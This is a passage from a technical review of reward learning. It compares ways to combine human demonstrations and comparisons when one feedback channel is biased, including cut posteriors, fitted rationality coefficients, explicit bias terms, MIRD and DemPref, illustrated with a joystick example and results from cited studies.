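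A simulation with two variables shows why the designer should choose the influences together. Only the assumed distribution of variable 2 was wrong, so the obvious choice was to give variable 1 full influence and variable 2 none. Over 100 datasets, this improved the estimates of variable 2 and of the link between the variables, but it made the estimate of variable 1 worse. The ordinary posterior had underestimated the link, so errors in variable 2 had less effect on variable 1 than they did once the link was corrected. When Kock and colleagues scored the whole model at once, intermediate influences did better than any combination of full cuts and full influence.

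In reward learning, the corresponding method would raise the demonstration likelihood to a power γ_D and the stop-signal likelihood to a power γ_S while learning θ from the comparisons at full strength. The best values again depend on each other. Suppose each suspect channel has a variance of 0.0025 and a bias of 0.1. If the learner uses only one of them, that channel should have an influence of 0.2. If it uses both and one misunderstanding biases them in the same direction, their errors reinforce each other and the best influence falls to 0.11 each. If the biases are equal and opposite, they cancel and both channels should have full influence.

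A designer therefore needs to know whether the same errors appear in different channels, and how large each channel's errors are. The designer can measure both by having the person give every kind of feedback on each of several tasks with known rewards. Searching by trial is also possible, but with three suspect channels in MAVRL and steps of 0.1, there are 1,331 combinations, each requiring its own training run. The designer would need something like Bayesian optimisation to make that search practical.

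## Repairing the demonstration model or widening the posterior instead

Cut and semi-modular posteriors leave the wrong demonstration model in place and limit its influence on the reward. A designer can also correct the model, so that the ordinary joint posterior is safe to use, or widen the posterior to cover all the rewards that the conflicting channels support. Several of these alternatives, unlike the cut, have been tested in reward-learning experiments, including small studies with people.

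### Fitting the rationality coefficient

The simplest repair is to measure β_D instead of assuming it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this with a calibration phase in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They tell the person which reward to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. The learner then uses that β to infer rewards it does not know.

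They tested the method in grids whose squares had four colours, each worth a different reward. The calibration used four known rewards with five pieces of feedback each, and the learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β did almost as well as the true one. The usual default of β = 1 did much worse when the feedback was very noisy.

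Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues prove why. If a person always makes the best choice, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β, so assuming a low value does little harm. But if the person makes a mistake that lowers the reward by Δ, that mistake has a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the model with the true reward. When Δ is 1, this limit is 37% for a β of 1 and one in 22,000 for a β of 10, the value used in MAVRL for the corrupted demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low β when in doubt. In a joint posterior, this advice applies only to the suspect channel, because lowering β_P as well would give the demonstrations more weight.

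#### People with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases that no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and a tendency to notice only the most intense moments of an experience. For a person with both biases, regret (scaled so that a random policy scores 1) fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with the fitted β. A learner given the biases had a regret of 0.05.

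Calibrating β on known rewards did not help with new ones when the person was optimistic, meaning they overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the best-fitting β varied a good deal from one reward to another. When the optimism was extreme, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally badly, and no choice of β could have singled out the right one.

Seven people then took part in a study whose interface made demonstrating hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values are probably too small, since they seem to treat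 35 trials as independent although each person contributed five.

One reason for that benefit is that the best kind of feedback depends on β. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when people were very noisy, even with the same β for both. Someone acting almost at random usually gives a demonstration that reveals little about the reward, whereas the two options in a comparison can be chosen to be informative. A learner that correctly models its demonstrator as unreliable will therefore request more comparisons, so it will also lose less information if the demonstrations are later removed.

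#### What a fitted β does with the joystick

For the person whose joystick pulls toward the rug, the result depends on the calibration tasks. If the clean path is the correct choice in all of them, this person chooses correctly only 20% of the time and the fitted β is zero. The learner then ignores the demonstrations, as it would if they had been cut.

Suppose the short path is right in half of the tasks. The joystick helps in those, and the person chooses correctly about 60% of the time overall, which gives a fitted β of 0.39. The ten demonstrations then subtract 2.4 from the log odds of the true reward instead of 12, and the five comparisons, which add 10, outweigh them. But the learner treats the person's errors as independent, so the effect of a consistent bias still grows with each demonstration. The evidence is evenly balanced at about 43 demonstrations, and beyond that it favors the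 wrong reward.

Ghosal and colleagues mention that a designer without calibration tasks could fit β to ordinary demonstrations by averaging over possible rewards. In the joystick example, this only slows the shift toward the wrong reward. The best β is zero under the true reward and 1.4 under the wrong one, and each further demonstration lowers the log odds of the true reward by about 0.19 on average. Fitting β works well when people's errors are mostly random, because it keeps information that a cut would discard. A cut is better when the errors tend in the same direction and there are many demonstrations.

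### Why a lower β is not a lower γ

Reducing β_D weakens the demonstrations, as does reducing the influence parameter γ, but the two operations have different effects. Multiplying β by a factor γ gives

exp(γβQ_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(γβQ_θ(s, b))

whereas raising the likelihood to the power γ gives

exp(γβQ_θ(s, a)) / [Σ_b exp(βQ_θ(s, b))]^γ

Raising the demonstration likelihood to a power below 1 and lowering β by the same factor give the same numerator but different denominators, both of which depend on the reward. The power widens the uncertainty around the reward that best fits the demonstrations without moving it. Lowering β also moves the best-fitting reward, because the data determine only the product of β and the reward.

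With β_D = 2, the joystick demonstrations alone favour a reward gap of −0.7 between the clean path and the short one. Setting γ to 0.25 leaves that value unchanged but quadruples the variance. Cutting β_D to 0.5 instead shifts the value to −2.8, with sixteen times the original variance. The learner then infers that the person likes the rug more strongly, but it is less certain of this.

The two settings also have different meanings. Setting a low β means assuming that the person's choices are scattered, which enough data can refute. The power γ reflects only how much the designer wants to learn from those choices, so it remains a sensible setting for someone who is consistently wrong.

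### Giving the bias its own parameter

Since the trouble with a fitted β is that it treats a shared error as many separate ones, the natural remedy is a parameter for the shared error. Suppose the demonstrations measure θ + δ instead of θ, where δ is the same for every demonstration and has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Averaging over δ gives the demonstration estimate a total variance of v_D + τ² around the true reward, so its precision is

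1 / (v_D + τ²)

However many demonstrations the learner collects, this can never exceed 1/τ².

If τ equals the actual size of the bias, the demonstrations get the same weight as with the best γ. But the designer can keep τ fixed as demonstrations accumulate, while γ has to be lowered.

As τ grows without limit, the demonstrations stop informing θ. In the joystick example, the log odds of the clean path are 2θ − λ. If the prior on the push λ is flat, then for every reward there is some push that fits the demonstrations equally well. Averaging over λ gives a term that does not depend on θ, so the joint posterior is the cut posterior. A designer who is completely unsure about the bias can therefore get the same protection from ordinary Bayesian inference as from a cut.

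Choosing a finite τ means guessing the size of the bias. The table gives the expected squared error in the running example, with v_P = 0.04 and v_D = 0.0025.

| Actual bias | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | Cut | Joint, no bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.0345 | 0.040 | 0.224 |

The generous prior does slightly better than the cut at all three biases. The tight prior is excellent for small biases but nearly four times worse than the cut when the bias is 0.5.

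A designer who thinks the joystick either works or is badly broken could put half the prior probability on a bias of exactly zero and half on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the two channels' estimates differ by 0.1, the probability that the demonstrations are unbiased rises to 82%. It falls to 23% at a difference of 0.5 and below 0.01% at a difference of 1. As the difference grows, the learner comes closer to cutting out the demonstrations, assuming the comparisons are sound.

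#### Where a bias term beats a cut

The strongest reason to model the bias is that one bias may affect several reward weights. Suppose the comparisons cover the rug but not the stairwell, and the joystick shifts the demonstrated estimates of both weights by the same unknown amount. Subtracting the demonstrated rug estimate from the demonstrated stairwell estimate cancels the bias. Adding this difference to the rug weight from the comparisons gives an estimate of the stairwell weight with a variance of 0.045. After a cut, the learner would have only the prior for the stairwell weight, with a variance of 1.

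This works only if the shift is the same in both places. If the joystick pulls toward the rug but behaves normally near the stairs, the learner adjusts a good measurement and misjudges the stairwell by the full size of the rug bias. A cut requires no such assumption about the form of the error.

### Learning the bias from known tasks

Designers who cannot write down the bias can try to learn it from examples. Supervised reward inference, from Schwarzer and colleagues, trains a neural network on many tasks with known rewards. For each task, the network receives a set of demonstrations and learns to predict the reward of other states. Given demonstrations of a new task, it predicts the reward without a likelihood model of how people act.

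Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the predictions converge on the average reward under the correct posterior as the training data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, a sufficiently flexible network, perfect training, and new demonstrations that come from the same distribution as the old ones. Under these conditions, the network can recover the goal from demonstrations with consistent errors, such as those made with a joystick that always pulls the same way, provided that different goals still lead to different behaviour.

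The experiments used a simulated robot arm, which scored 1 if it reached the goal and 0 if it got no closer than it started. One task was to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only gestured toward the goal and never touched the object. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Ordinary imitation methods scored zero or less.

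The method needs a lot of supervision. In another test, the demonstrator circled a point that was not the goal. The table shows how the score depended on the number of training tasks and the number of states with known rewards in each task.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
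| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The demonstrators were scripts, and no one yet knows how many tasks the method would need with people. When the labelled states did not cover regions that the robot later explored, the network sometimes predicted high rewards there, which the robot could exploit. A new joystick would break the assumption that old and new demonstrations come from the same distribution.

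The network returns a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty, so its output can't go directly into a joint posterior. A designer could hold out some tasks with known rewards, measure the network's mean squared error on them, and use that error as the variance of the network's estimate when combining it with the comparisons. This could be much better than a cut for a fleet of identical robots with a good simulator, but a cut is far easier for one household with a few dozen demonstrations.

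### Reliability that differs between features

A demonstrator may be careful about one feature and careless about another. Someone carrying a coffee cup past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature i its own rationality coefficient β_i, so that the probability of a trajectory ξ is

p(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(ξ))

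where φ_i(ξ) is the total amount of feature i along the trajectory. If β_i is zero, the likelihood does not depend on θ_i and the demonstrations contain no direct evidence about that weight. This amounts to a cut for one feature, with the others left connected.

The method finds neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because neglected features vary more than those people control closely. The robot compares this variation with simulated examples of neglected and closely controlled features, names the features it is unsure about, and asks people to attend to them in new demonstrations. It then gives those features a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

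In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, explanations of this kind raised the normalised reward by 0.021, while it fell by 0.018 when people got no guidance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the feature-specific weights. When the researchers gave every feature the same β, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017. When they used the feature-specific weights in all conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detection step.

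Detection by variation would fail on the joystick because a steady pull toward the rug makes the demonstrations consistent, which the method would treat as evidence of careful attention. Setting β_i to zero for the rug by hand would help, but the pull could still distort other weights. The short path is also the quick one, so the learned reward might put too much weight on speed. A designer who knows which feature an interface distorts should therefore check what else changes with it before relying on a zero β_i for that feature alone.

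### Widening the posterior when the sources conflict

The methods so far require some idea of how the demonstrations go wrong, or at least the knowledge that they are the faulty channel. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) drops this requirement. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Two methods infer conflicting rewards, each with confidence, and at least one is wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods, the usual way to combine the sources, tends to concentrate probability on a compromise that neither source supports. The paper aims instead for a broader distribution that a robot can act on while it learns more.

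They propose four desiderata for such a distribution:

1. It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case the sources are wrong about different features.
2. It should include all the intermediate trade-offs between features.
3. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, so should the rewards in the distribution.
4. The behaviour favoured by each source should be about equally common.

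The strong version of the third applies to each feature separately. The medium version applies only when the two sources lead to the same behaviour overall, and the weak version applies only when all the feature-by-feature mixtures lead to the same behaviour.

#### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of reward weights. To draw one reward, it:

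1. draws a proportion b between 0 and 1;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, each from an agent that pursues the first source's reward with probability b and the second's otherwise;
3. uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

Repeating these steps gives a distribution over rewards, each of which leads to behaviour whose average features lie between those produced by the two original rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, if the agent acts with the same amount of randomness as the simulated ones, acting on any of these rewards earns at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two originals. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for all the feature-by-feature mixtures of the two rewards, which gives more protection but less guidance.

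They compared both with five simpler methods.

| Method | Feature mixtures | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreed behaviour | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | no | no | medium | no |
| Gaussian noise around the true reward | yes | yes | none | no |
| Weighted averages of the two rewards | no | no | medium | roughly |
| Weighted averages of all feature mixtures | yes | yes | weak | roughly |
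| Feature mixtures, all equally likely | yes | no | weak | yes |
| MIRD | no | no | strong | yes |
| MIRD-IF | yes | yes | weak | yes |

The Gaussian method is a small joint posterior, formed by multiplying one likelihood per source. It centres on the average of the two rewards, and its width is the same whether they agree or conflict.

#### The kitchen tests

In a simulated kitchen, a robot could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast, and could not undo any step. Its planner avoided actions that would prevent it from doing well under rewards in the distribution. In the first test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. With methods that included feature-by-feature mixtures, the robot kept the flour, since pasta would be best if both sources were wrong about their favourites. With MIRD, it made dough, which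 could become either cake or toast. The right choice depends on whether one trusts that at least one source's favourite is correct, and no distribution can support both choices.

When both sources favoured cake, every method baked one except the Gaussian, which assigned a probability of about 22% to the person disliking cake. When the sources disagreed and one preference was expressed more strongly, the two MIRD methods were the least likely to follow only the stronger preference, though they sometimes did nothing. These tests used five random seeds, mostly hand-written rewards and no human feedback. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test how well the distributions work for choosing questions, one of the distributions' two intended uses.

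#### Symmetry against one-way trust

MIRD in its standard form treats the two sources alike, while a cut lets only the trusted source influence the reward. Suppose the comparisons favour the clean path and the joystick demonstrations favour the rug. A robot that drew a reward from MIRD's distribution and acted on it would cross the rug about half the time. Once the comparisons clearly favoured the clean path, adding more would not change this, because MIRD starts from two finished reward functions and ignores how much data produced each. With a cut, the robot would learn the reward from the comparisons alone and stay off the rug.

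MIRD does better than the cut if the comparisons are at fault, for example because people choose the cliff road expecting the car to drive perfectly. The cut would then be confidently wrong, while MIRD would leave the safe road as an option. MIRD suits a designer who sees a conflict but has no evidence about which channel caused it, especially if the robot can wait or ask. A designer with partial evidence could draw b from a lopsided distribution, such as one that takes 90% of the trajectories from the comparisons' reward on average. If both channels share a fault, both methods fail, since MIRD follows whatever the two channels agree on.

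### Demonstrations first, preferences afterwards

Roboticists often start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which takes this approach. The demonstrations provide a rough prior over rewards and also help the robot choose which comparisons to ask for. The later comparisons do not override the demonstrations, which remain in the prior, so the result is still the ordinary joint posterior.

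The demonstrations' share of the estimate shrinks slowly as people answer more comparisons. In the running example, the demonstrations carry as much weight as 400 close comparisons. With 25 comparisons, the demonstrations determine 94% of the estimate, and it would take 3,600 comparisons to bring their share down to 10%.

In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, DemPref learned as much from one demonstration and ten comparisons as a learner using only comparisons did from 30 in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a Fetch robot arm. On the arm, however, starting with three demonstrations worked less well than starting with one, although still better than starting with none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm, so additional demonstrations concentrated the prior further from the true reward. A cut would have prevented this, but would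 also have lost the benefit of starting with a demonstration.

They set β_D to 0.02, so each demonstration had little influence to begin with. Because DemPref leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, lowering β_D has exactly the same effect as lowering γ. The demonstration term is then exp(β_D θ · Φ), where Φ is the sum of the demonstrated features, and its logarithm is linear in θ. Each new demonstration therefore pushes the estimate just as hard no matter how far the estimate has already moved, until it reaches the limit on the size of the weights.

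#### A reward that never sees the demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) come closer to a cut. Their agent first imitates an expert's play. People then compare clips of the agent's own play, and a separate reward model learns from those comparisons. In the basic version, the demonstrations never enter the reward model's training data and affect it only by changing which clips people compare.

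Demonstrations helped greatly in four of the nine games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone made no progress because random play never reached anything worth comparing. They hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game that the expert played rather poorly. The basic version protects the reward but not the policy, which still trains on a term that favours the expert's actions. A designer who removes demonstrations from the reward therefore has to check whether they still shape behaviour in other ways. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the policy term during training but saw no significant improvement.

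In another version, they automatically created extra comparisons by labelling each demonstration clip as better than a clip of the agent's early play, so that the demonstrations informed the reward again. This improved results in three games that are hard to explore but worsened them in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

#### Using demonstrations only to choose the questions

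DemPref's two uses of demonstrations suggest a compromise that nobody appears to have tested. The robot could keep two beliefs. It would choose which comparisons to ask for using a joint belief, based on both the demonstrations and the answers, and decide how to act using a cut belief, based on the answers alone. A bad demonstration could then waste questions but could not change how the robot interprets the answers.

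Choosing questions from the joint belief could still leave gaps. If the joystick demonstrations lead the joint belief to put high probability on the person liking the rug, the robot will ask few questions about rugs, and the cut belief will stay uncertain about the rug's weight. Choosing some of the questions from the cut belief instead would prevent this but give up part of the head start.
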